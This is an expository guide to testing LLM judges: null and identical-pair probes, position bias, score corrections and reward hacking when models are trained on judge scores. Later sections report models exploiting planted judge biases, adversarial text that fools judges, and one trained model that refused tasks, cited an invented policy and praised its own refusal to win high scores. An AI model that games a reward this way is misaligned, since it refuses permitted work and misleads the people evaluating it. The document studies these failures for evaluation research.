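A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, so it has no null floor to measure. The null test for such a judge is to give it two identical responses, for which the only correct verdict is a tie.

Food researchers had already tested people with identical pairs. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues gave consumers pairs of supposedly identical potato chips, orange juices or cookies. Most reported a preference, even though "no preference" was an option. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (2014), Christensen, Ennis and colleagues discuss using the usual rate of such false preferences as a baseline for real comparisons. The rate can differ between products, so testers of AI judges should measure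 it on their own material.

The judge's prompt has to allow ties. A judge that must name a winner makes no mistake by picking one of two copies.

### Copies, blanks and rewordings

Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three kinds of pairs in which neither answer was better.

| Pair | Comparisons | Winner chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of an ordinary answer | 40 | 0 |
| Two blank answers | 80 | 80 |
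| Two wordings of the same content | 120 | 120 |

Pooling the first two rows gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which doesn't match the rate for either kind of pair. The blank pairs matter in practice because two chatbots can fail on the same question, and this judge would still pick a winner.

The judge declared a tie on every pair of identical responses but never on two wordings of the same content. It probably noticed that the identical responses matched rather than judging them equally good. Failing the identical-pair test is therefore a serious fault, but passing it is weak evidence that the judge can recognize equal quality.

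Newer judges show a similar gap. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 comparisons of identical answers and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. When they added source labels and a block of repeated evidence to one answer in each pair, which added no new information, Claude chose that answer in 51% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47%. Answers padded without citations almost always lost, so length wasn't the reason.

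### What swapping the order separates

To find out why a judge picks a winner between equally good answers, the tester runs each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Swapping two identical answers produces the same prompt, so it only measures noise. The table shows Usami and colleagues' results for 60 pairs of reworded answers.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
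|---|---|---|---|
| Same content wins twice | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Same position wins twice | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| A winner in one order, a tie in the other | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Tie twice (the right result) | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| False-preference rate | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |

The false-preference rate is the share of all verdicts that name a winner:

false preference = content share + position share + ½ × one-sided share

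The one-sided share is the share of pairs in the third row. The formula halves it because only one of the two verdicts in each pair is false. For Qwen2.5-14B, the formula gives 27/60 + 32/60 + ½ × 1/60 ≈ 0.992.

If each chatbot's answers appear equally often in each position, position errors favor neither chatbot, but they move the measured win rate toward 50%. Suppose version B of the medication chatbot gives the better answer in 70% of comparisons, and position alone decides half of the verdicts. B's measured win rate is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.

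Swapping the order of two responses doesn't cancel a judge's preference based on their content. If the judge favors response B's wording, B benefits in both orders. Whether this is a fault depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

These counts can't distinguish a real preference from random verdicts. A judge that decided each verdict by coin toss would pick the same content twice in about 30 of the 60 pairs and the same position twice in the other 30, close to Qwen2.5-14B's 27 and 32. Judging each pair more than once in each order would help, because random verdicts would change between runs while a stable preference would persist.

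### What the usual correction hides

A common remedy comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only if the same answer won twice, and otherwise recorded a tie. They had found that judges always tied on identical answers, but when GPT-4 compared two similar answers from the same model, its verdicts stayed consistent in only 65% of cases when the order was swapped.

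This rule would cut Llama 3.1 8B's false wins on the reworded pairs from 100% to 3% (2 of 60), making it look like an excellent judge. But the rule can also discard correct choices when one answer is better. Usami and colleagues also built pairs in which one answer contained one more required point than the other. Llama chose the better answer in 61% of these comparisons and the worse one in 39%, and it never declared a tie. The share of pairs it got right in both orders must therefore exceed the share it got wrong in both by 22 percentage points. Under the two-order rule, the better answer would win between 22% and 61% of the pairs.

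The overall share of wins for each position can also hide position bias. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders on half of the pairs, and the second in both orders on the rest, would give each position 50% of the wins without responding to content. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where three judges compared summaries, DeepSeek V4-Flash picked the first position in both orders on 38 pairs and the second on 68. It therefore picked the same position in both orders on 106 pairs, but the difference between the two positions was only 30.

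Position bias can also vary with the material. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small bias on MT-Bench, where the first position's share of wins was 4 points from half. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge*, it picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on one pair. The two studies may also have used different prompts, but either way the MT-Bench result was a poor guide to the model's bias when comparing summaries.

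*LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses containing advertisements, with ties allowed. On average, 31% of verdicts failed to change as they should when the order was swapped, and even the best judge failed on 24%. However, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends on how close the two responses are, and that the comparisons contributing most to it often matter least for the ranking. This is more reassuring for someone ranking chatbots that differ widely in quality than for the medication company, which is choosing between two versions of the same chatbot and will have many close pairs.

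### A stricter prompt can hide real differences

Telling the judge to declare more ties is one way to reduce false preferences. Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to choose a tie whenever two answers differed only in things like wording, style or length.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Winner chosen between equally good answers | 25.8% | 0% |
| Better answer chosen, one required point more | 94% | 50% |
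| Better answer chosen, five required points more | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt removed the false preferences, but the judge now missed half of the small differences, calling a tie each time. The prompt made the judge require a larger difference in quality before naming a winner, but didn't make it better at detecting small ones. If the test had included only equal pairs and pairs with large differences, the change would have looked like a pure improvement.

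Zhao, Wang and Chen tested five increasingly strict prompts on two sets of 100 pairs. One set contained nearly equal answers, where one had citations and the other was slightly more specific, and human annotators mostly called them ties. The other set contained pairs with a real gap in quality. Both final answers were right, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

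| Instruction to the judge | Near-equal pairs: citations win (highest of three judges) | Real gap: GPT-5.5 picks the better answer | Real gap: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Real gap: DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 50.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 0% | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
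| Put correctness first, with support and specific reasoning as tiebreakers | 0% | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Choose a tie if both final answers are correct | 0% | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The collapse in the last row isn't surprising, because the judges followed the prompt. The row above is more worrying, because Claude still missed more than a quarter of the real gaps even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to reward better support. The mildest warning was enough to stop citations from winning on the near-equal pairs, and it reduced the share of real gaps detected by at most three points. A tester should therefore try a mild instruction first and make it stricter only if false preferences remain.

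Missing a real difference is an especially serious error for a pairwise judge, because finding differences is a major reason to use one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale of 0 to 100, and the two responses in a pair got the same score about two-thirds of the time. When it compared them directly, it tied on only 3.9% of pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but one response was better by the reference standard, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time in direct comparison, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

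### Pairs with a known winner

A judge that always declares a tie passes every test in which the two responses are equal. For each equal pair, the tester therefore also needs a pair in which one response is known to be better.

Usami and colleagues tested two judges from the Qwen family, each under a neutral prompt and a strict one. They used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies a better and a worse answer to each question. For the null test, they showed the judge two copies of the better answer. For the usefulness test, they showed it the better and worse answers in both orders. These two answers differed in length by at most 20 words, which limited how much length could help the judge choose between them.

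Neither judge picked a winner between identical responses under either prompt. With no failures in 102 trials, the upper bound on the false-preference rate was 2.9% for all four combinations of judge and prompt, so the null test couldn't distinguish them. But in the usefulness test, both judges reached the required lower bound of 75% under the neutral prompt and missed it under the strict prompt, with lower bounds of 74.5% and 53.9%.

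A later run on the same items used two other judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss. This time the null test found a problem. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss chose a winner between two identical responses in 2 of 102 trials, too often to meet the 5% limit.

A judge can pass overall and still do badly on a subset. The judge that passed on 485 items picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) about following precise instructions. If every comparison counts equally, it must have been right on at least 82% of the other items to reach 75% overall. Ties also count as misses, so the 38% doesn't mean that it usually preferred the worse answer. Even so, anyone using it to compare how well chatbots follow instructions would miss many of the differences.

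The test should also show the judge as many responses as it sees in real use, because results with two responses may not hold for a judge that normally sees three. In a small follow-up with 32 programming tasks, Usami and colleagues showed the judge a third program that it wasn't allowed to choose. Without the third program, Qwen3.8 had correctly called a tie on every pair of equivalent programs under the neutral prompt. When a faulty third program was visible, it called a tie on only 86%. For pairs with one correct and one faulty program, the third program was another correct one, and Qwen3.8's success rate rose from 92% to 98%, perhaps because it had something to check the others against. The extra program made no difference to gpt-oss.

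For the medication chatbot, the tester could take one good answer to each of 100 questions and build four pairs from it:

1. The answer and an exact copy, judged once.
2. The answer and a paraphrase that a pharmacist has confirmed is equally good, judged in both orders.
3. The answer and a version without the dose, judged in both orders.
4. The answer and a version with ten times the dose, judged in both orders.

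This takes 700 judge calls, plus a few for blank pairs. The first two kinds should give ties, and the last two should give wins for the original. The missing dose shows whether the judge still detects a modest gap after any change to its prompt. The tenfold dose may be too obvious to show this.

The tester should report results for each kind of pair separately for every important type of question. If only 25 of the 100 questions are about drug interactions, even a perfect result on them leaves an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate for that type.

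## How far a failed probe should lower trust in the metric

A tester who runs all of these probes will almost certainly find a failure, and most failures are no reason to throw the metric away. The right response depends on how large the failure is, which systems benefit from it and what people use the score for. The decision takes five steps:

1. Confirm the failure by running the same probe on fresh items.
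2. Compare its size with the difference that the metric is meant to detect.
3. Check whether it affects all systems equally.
4. Find out whether anyone is optimizing against the score, for example by training a model on it.
5. Keep the metric, restrict its use, correct its scores or drop it.

The test plan should state what follows from a result as well as the pass marks. DeShong and colleagues, for example, would call one of their two dental coaching models better only if every judge they had kept and at least one commercial judge clearly agreed, with none clearly opposed. One model led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and metric, but the comparison didn't meet this rule, so they described their choice as a "lean".

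### Confirming the failure and measuring its size

The worst of many probe results is usually partly bad luck. Suppose a judge's true failure rate is 5% on each of 20 independent probes, and each probe uses 100 answers. The chance that at least one probe will show nine or more failures is 73%. Reporting only that probe would make the judge's failure rate look almost twice as high as it is. Repeating the probe on 100 new questions gives a fair estimate, and the tester should use the second figure even if it is lower. The tester should check the edits first, since faulty edits can make a perfect judge fail.

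The next step is to work out how much the failure could move the comparison. For a shortcut, this is the size of its effect multiplied by the difference in how often the systems use it. In the invented keyword test, a sentence that merely named the right topics added 0.087 to the score of a weak answer. Suppose 40% of each chatbot version's answers are weak, and the sentence appears in 30% of version B's weak answers and 10% of version A's. The shortcut then gives B an unfair advantage of

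0.087 × 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.007

The company will release B if its gain is at least 0.03. The shortcut doesn't change that decision if B's measured gain is 0.05, but it does if the measured gain is 0.032, because the real gain is then only about 0.025.

If both versions used the sentence equally often, the comparison would be unaffected, but both averages would be too high. The company could still say that B is better than A, but not that B's answers meet 80% of the criteria.

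### Failures that favor some systems

Unequal errors can be hard to see because a judge's general harshness hides them. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, had eleven models grade one another's conversations and then separated harshness from favoritism:

favoritism = score − model's average from all judges − judge's average for all models + overall average

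The weakest model gained the most from grading itself, 12.9 points. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of model, since the judges' average scores differed by up to 32 points and the models' by up to 30.

A model that judges harshly can still favor its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and placed their own an average of 1.22 positions too high. One of them, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, evidently because it scored those even more harshly.

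A judge's errors can also favor strong systems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 judges on answers from 15 models. The judges accepted most correct answers regardless of which model wrote them, but how well they caught wrong answers depended heavily on the model. Weaker models made more surface errors, which are easier to spot, so a strong model's mistakes are more likely to pass.

The tester can't assume which way the error goes, and adding more judges is only a partial check. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis by the Arena team, which runs a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Even when all twelve AI judges chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, since tastes differ and each comparison had only one vote. But the judges agreed with one another far more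 often than with the voters, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If people have labeled some of the responses, the tester can estimate what the score would have been without the judge's mistakes. For a judge that passes or fails each response, two error figures matter. Sensitivity here means the share of good responses that the judge passes (not its reaction to edits, as in the perturbation tests). The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that it passes. The observed pass rate combines the two:

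observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. The table applies it to two invented systems.

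| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.533 | 0.47 / 0.85 = 0.553 |

System A was three points ahead only because the judge passed its bad responses at twice the rate it passed System B's. After the correction, B is two points ahead.

The reversal depends on measuring the error rates separately for each system. Using the average false-positive rate of 0.15 for both would give A 0.563 and B 0.525, which widens A's lead. The formula would then subtract the same number from both scores and divide both by the same number, which cannot change their order as long as the judge passes good responses more often than bad ones.

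*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can mislead. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. A judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in biology.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
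|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge (PPI++) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. This was mainly because the judge's sensitivity differed between the models. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its false-positive rates were closer, at 60.5% for Qwen and 65.2% for Gemma.

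Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. For Gemma, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was only 0.094. The correction divides by this difference, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost eleven. A difference this small means the judge barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and no formula can supply the missing information.

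The method in the last row, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on all test responses − judge's average on the labeled responses)

The factor λ shrinks toward zero when the judge's verdicts carry little information about the labels, so a poor judge does less damage. In biology, only PPI++ got the direction right, but even its interval missed the true value.

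Finding no significant difference between a judge's error rates for two models isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both. In mathematics, the judge's overall quality (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) didn't differ significantly between the two models, but correcting their scores with shared error rates turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero.

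### Why null responses can't supply the false-positive rate

The formula needs the share of a system's real wrong answers that the judge passes. Blanks and stock openings are a different population, and using their rate can produce nonsense. Qwen2.5-72B passed 66.8% of the null responses that Zhao and colleagues tried. Putting that rate into the formula for system A gives

(0.60 − 0.668) / (0.95 − 0.668) = −0.24

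which is impossible for a pass rate. The error can also go the other way. A judge that rejects every blank has a null rate of 0, which would raise A's score to 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. If it passes 20% of A's real wrong answers, the right figure is still 0.533. A fluent answer with one wrong step is much harder to reject than a blank page.

Planted errors are closer to real mistakes, but they have the same problem if they are unusually easy or hard to spot. The tester therefore needs people to label real responses. For the medication chatbot, a pharmacist could mark a random sample of each version's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

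The tester has to sample items at random or correct for how they were chosen. Checking only risky items helps find mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In tests on chatbot votes by Ba and colleagues, the panel of judges was wrong on 34.3% of items overall and 19.5% of the half that looked safest. It must therefore have been wrong on about 49% of the riskier half, so labeling only those items would make the panel look about as accurate as random guessing between two options.

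Scores corrected using old labels may be wrong for a new system. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes checking each new system by having people label a few of its responses. The average difference between their labels and the corrected scores should be about zero. If it isn't, the tester should recalibrate with more labels or stop reporting absolute scores for that system. The check tests only the average, so even if a system passes, its scores for a particular type of question could still be wrong.

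### How many labels a correction needs

The corrected figures for A and B have a wide margin of error. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers from each system, and people label another 400 from each, half of them good and half bad. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, B's lead of 0.020 has a 95% interval from about −0.054 to 0.093. The data no longer support the claim that A is better, but they don't show that B is better either. Distinguishing a difference this small from zero would take about 14 times as many answers and labels.

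In this example, the judge adds nothing to the labels. Averaging the 400 labels for each system would give a margin of ±0.069, slightly narrower than the ±0.074 from the judge and the correction together. With unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected margin would shrink to ±0.050, narrower than with the labels alone but still too wide to separate the two systems.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats the labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses, it must classify at least 85% of each correctly, even in the most favorable case and with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, the Arena team's voting site, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. The correction reduced bias for all six models they studied on Chatbot Arena, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank similar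 models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also cites a 2025 proof that a judge no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

A tester who has a few hundred labels and is comparing two similar systems may therefore do better to ignore the judge and report the results from the labels alone. Correcting the judge's scores is more useful when there are many responses and the judge is already accurate.

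### Updating belief in the metric

Testers can't use the formula to work out how much to trust a metric if nobody has labels for it. A probe result can still change their opinion of the metric, but the size of the change depends on how often good metrics fail the same probe.

Suppose that, before testing, the tester thinks there is a 70% chance that the metric is sound, meaning that it ranks ordinary systems correctly. Some probes fail in 90% of unsound metrics and 10% of sound ones. After such a failure, the chance that the metric is sound is

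(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.21

An adversarial search, which tries many texts until one fools the metric, is different because it usually succeeds. If it succeeds against 95% of unsound metrics and 80% of sound ones, the chance becomes

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.56 / 0.845 = 0.66

The table adds what the tester should believe if the metric passes.

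| Result | In unsound metrics | In sound metrics | Chance that the metric is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the ordinary probe | 90% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Passes the ordinary probe | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Fails the adversarial search | 95% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Survives the adversarial search | 5% | 20% | 0.90 |

Withstanding a serious adversarial search is good evidence that a metric is trustworthy, even though failing one is little evidence against it. A weak search that rarely succeeds against any metric provides almost no evidence either way.

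The percentages are invented, but there is some evidence that a determined search can fool most judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs and models that check answers during training, describes a search through judges' own likely outputs that found text pushing the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. The higher figures show what an attacker could achieve, not the error rates on normal responses.

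Failures with the same cause shouldn't count as separate evidence. A second ordinary failure would lower the chance that the metric is sound from 0.21 to 0.03 if it were independent of the first, but failing a reworded version of the same probe adds very little evidence.

The meaning of "sound" also depends on how the metric is used. A sound training target must hold up against responses nobody has seen yet, so an adversarial failure is much stronger evidence against it. If the search succeeded against only 20% of sound training targets, a failure would lower the same 70% belief to 33%. The tester should probably also start below 70%, because this standard is harder to meet.

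### Should contrived failures count?

One view is that failures on bizarre inputs have little to do with a metric's quality. A company comparing two ordinary chatbots will never see one answer a medical question with text that imitates the judge's prompt. Human graders can be fooled too. Rejecting every metric that someone can break might leave no metric, or one that is harder to fool but worse at ranking real answers.

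The opposing view is that current responses are a poor guide to future ones, because developers and training both favor whatever raises the score. The model that learned to begin almost every answer with a stock opening did so without anyone intending it. On this view, if a metric fails on a contrived input, optimization will eventually find the same flaw.

Both sides could accept that a failure matters only if some system will produce the text that causes it. They disagree about how likely that is, and training experiments provide some evidence.

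### What training against a judge finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its scores. In each of eight runs, the judge's score included a bonus for one of four features (specific words, a fixed format, blessing phrases or self-praise), and each feature was tested on two datasets.

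The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were blessing phrases in an instruction-following dataset and the fixed format in a medical one. The researchers suspect that the model rarely wrote either of these and would have needed longer to discover them. The bonus was 0.5 in every case, far more than the 0.087 from the invented keyword sentence, so smaller biases might take longer to find or go unnoticed.

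Exploitation began at widely different times across the six runs. It generally began sooner for shortcuts that tended to appear in good answers early in training. On the instruction-following data, the specific words were slightly more common in good answers, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and wasn't exploited until around step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because rewarding good answers also spreads the features they already contain.

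The damage also varied with the planted bias. The medical model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the bonus for specific words raised it to 44.4, a smaller gain than without a planted bias.

To apply these results, a tester can count how often a contrived feature appears in the system's current responses. If it already appears, especially in good responses, training will probably find it. Its absence from a small sample is only weak evidence that training won't. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 99% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000, but a training run that generates a million responses will produce it about ten times, and each one may earn a reward.

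A judge's agreement with people or with a better judge doesn't predict how reliable it will be when models are trained on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained chat models on the small judges' scores and used the larger judge to check the results.

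| Small judge | Agreement with the larger judge (100 is perfect) | Larger judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| The same, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasons first, trained on the larger judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |

The last two judges agreed with the larger one almost equally often, but training against them produced very different results. The Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the judge in the bottom row appeared to succeed because it had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that banned it, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the larger judge's prompt to target the trick didn't stop it from working.

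The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the Llama model scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Two other chat models trained the same way did less well there. Still, without being told to cheat, a small model learned to refuse the task and praise its own response. A tester might have dismissed such a null response as contrived.

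Other evidence supports the first view. Mahmoud and colleagues used an AI model to classify 53,447 cases in which a training judge had wrongly credited a response. In 36% of these cases, the judge accepted part of a multi-part requirement. In 35%, it credited something the response never properly stated, and in 29% it accepted something related to what was required but not the same. The proportions hardly changed during training. A weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as a strong one, but they were of the same kinds. These are ordinary reading errors that a labeled sample of normal responses could have revealed without any adversarial search.

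Training can exploit both ordinary and bizarre errors in a metric, so a tester vetting a metric as a training target needs both labeled responses and adversarial probes. For comparing ordinary chatbots, the labeled responses matter much more.

### When training starts to do harm

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a weaker judge's scores and had a stronger judge grade the same responses every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined modestly, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

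The gap between the two judges alone doesn't show that the model was exploiting the weaker one, because one judge may simply be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness would shift one curve by the same amount throughout, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The evidence still isn't conclusive because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the stronger judge's errors could also have changed as the responses changed.

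A correction based on labels collected before training will become outdated as the false-positive rate rises, so the tester would need to collect new labels regularly.

Correct verdicts may not be enough to make a metric trustworthy. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a medical model with a strong judge and compared it with the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while the same kinds of judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. These weaknesses came mainly from omissions in the rubric, which correcting the judge's errors wouldn't fix.

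Training against a flawed judge can still be useful. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it was still higher than before training. The training judge's score did not reflect this decline, as it kept rising until the end or close to it.

One stopping signal needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of the study's main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from a panel of stronger judges.

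### Keep, restrict, correct or drop

The table matches the findings to the four actions.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The failure doesn't recur, or is too small to change the decision | Keep the metric and report the failure |
| The failure is confined to some items or uses | Restrict the metric to the others |
| The failure could change the decision, but the judge still separates good responses from bad ones and each system has enough labels | Correct the scores |
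| The judge barely separates good from bad, or the errors differ between systems and nobody can measure them | Drop the metric for that claim |

A tester can often restrict a metric's use without losing much. For an agent benchmark, this can mean removing the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. For a judge, it can mean using it only for the criteria it handles well. When Peng and colleagues tested judges on coding agents' work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on criteria about planning but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use. A tester could keep Sonnet for planning and use GPT-5.4 for tool use, where it scored 89.7%.

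The right response to a failed probe can also depend on how the metric is used. If version B of the medication chatbot leads by 0.05 and keywords account for only 0.007 of that, the company can keep the judge for this release, but it shouldn't train version C on the same judge's scores. The keyword sentence already appears in 30% of B's weak answers and raises the score by 0.087 each time, so training would very likely make it more common.

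## Repairing the metric and testing it again

A repair has to address the cause of the failure. For example, the medication judge's null floor of 0.4 comes from the rubric, so telling the judge to be stricter won't lower it.

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or unreadable responses reach the judge | Give them a fixed score before judging, and count them | Wrong for items where silence or refusal is right |
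| Criteria give credit for avoiding faults | Deduct points for faults, or give the credit only if the response attempts the task | Some versions make the score noisier |
| The judge doesn't know the right answer | Supply a reference answer | Someone has to write it |
| The judge credits vague or empty text | Rewrite the criterion or retrain the judge | The judge may start rejecting good answers |
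| The agent can tamper with the grading program | Run the program where the agent can't reach it | The change may break honest solutions |

### Empty responses and "does not" criteria

Code can catch blank responses before they reach the judge, but other null responses need their own criterion. The grading prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) lists cases such a criterion may need to cover, including placeholders, gibberish, off-topic text and refusals.

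The tester also has to decide which failures count as empty responses. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, grades an agent that runs out of turns as if it had returned an empty response. But it leaves out runs that hit the 60-minute time limit, which may inflate slow agents' scores.

One repair is to count "does not" criteria only if the response attempts the task. Suppose criteria 7 to 10 of the medication rubric count only when the answer meets criterion 1, "answers the question the user asked". An empty answer then gets 0. But for an answer with no faults, the verdict on criterion 1 is now worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, so random changes in that verdict add more noise to the score. If 2% of verdicts change between runs, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores of the same answer rises from 0.045 to about 0.08. A test with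 100 answers could no longer show that an edit shifts the average by less than 0.015. Deducting points for faults avoids this added noise, so it suits the medication rubric better.

Another option is to add a requirement to the prohibition. An empty answer passes "does not recommend more than the labeled dose" but fails "recommends a dose no higher than the labeled one." Ryu and colleagues require both parts of such a mixed criterion to hold. The drawback is that an answer with no dose now loses two points, one here and one on criterion 3.

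Garre and colleagues avoid the problem by passing a response only if it meets every criterion. By their count, an empty response meets 263 of the benchmark's 791 criteria, but it fails at least one in every task. But requiring a response to meet every criterion magnifies the judge's mistakes. Asgari and colleagues point out that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses will pass all ten.

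### Giving the judge something definite to look for

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a rubric that required a chatbot to ask where a patient lived. The chatbot only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 69.8% of the cases where it had credited the original. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figure was 95.0%. Some of the 69.8% may come from incomplete deletions, but the judge clearly often gave credit for content that wasn't there.

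The repair has the judge score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. It also rewords loose criteria, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and keeps a new wording only if it agrees better with reference judgments on held-out cases. Models trained with the whole method scored 6 to 20 points higher on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, than models trained with an unrepaired judge. The method also changed the training prompts and added a second reward, so the gain can't be credited to the new scoring rule alone.

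A reference answer helps most when the judge couldn't work out the answer alone. In Lin's exam study, judges with the full marking guidance gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers an average of 0.99. When judges didn't have the official answers, the differences between the models' scores shrank to about a third of their size on questions that a judge could check only against those answers, but persisted on a mathematics question that the judges could solve.

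Giving a judge a reference answer isn't enough to make it reject null responses, though. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every judge that accepted stock openings had the reference answer in its prompt.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues repaired this fault by retraining. They started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled these sentences as wrong answers. The table shows how often each version accepted the ten null responses.

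| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

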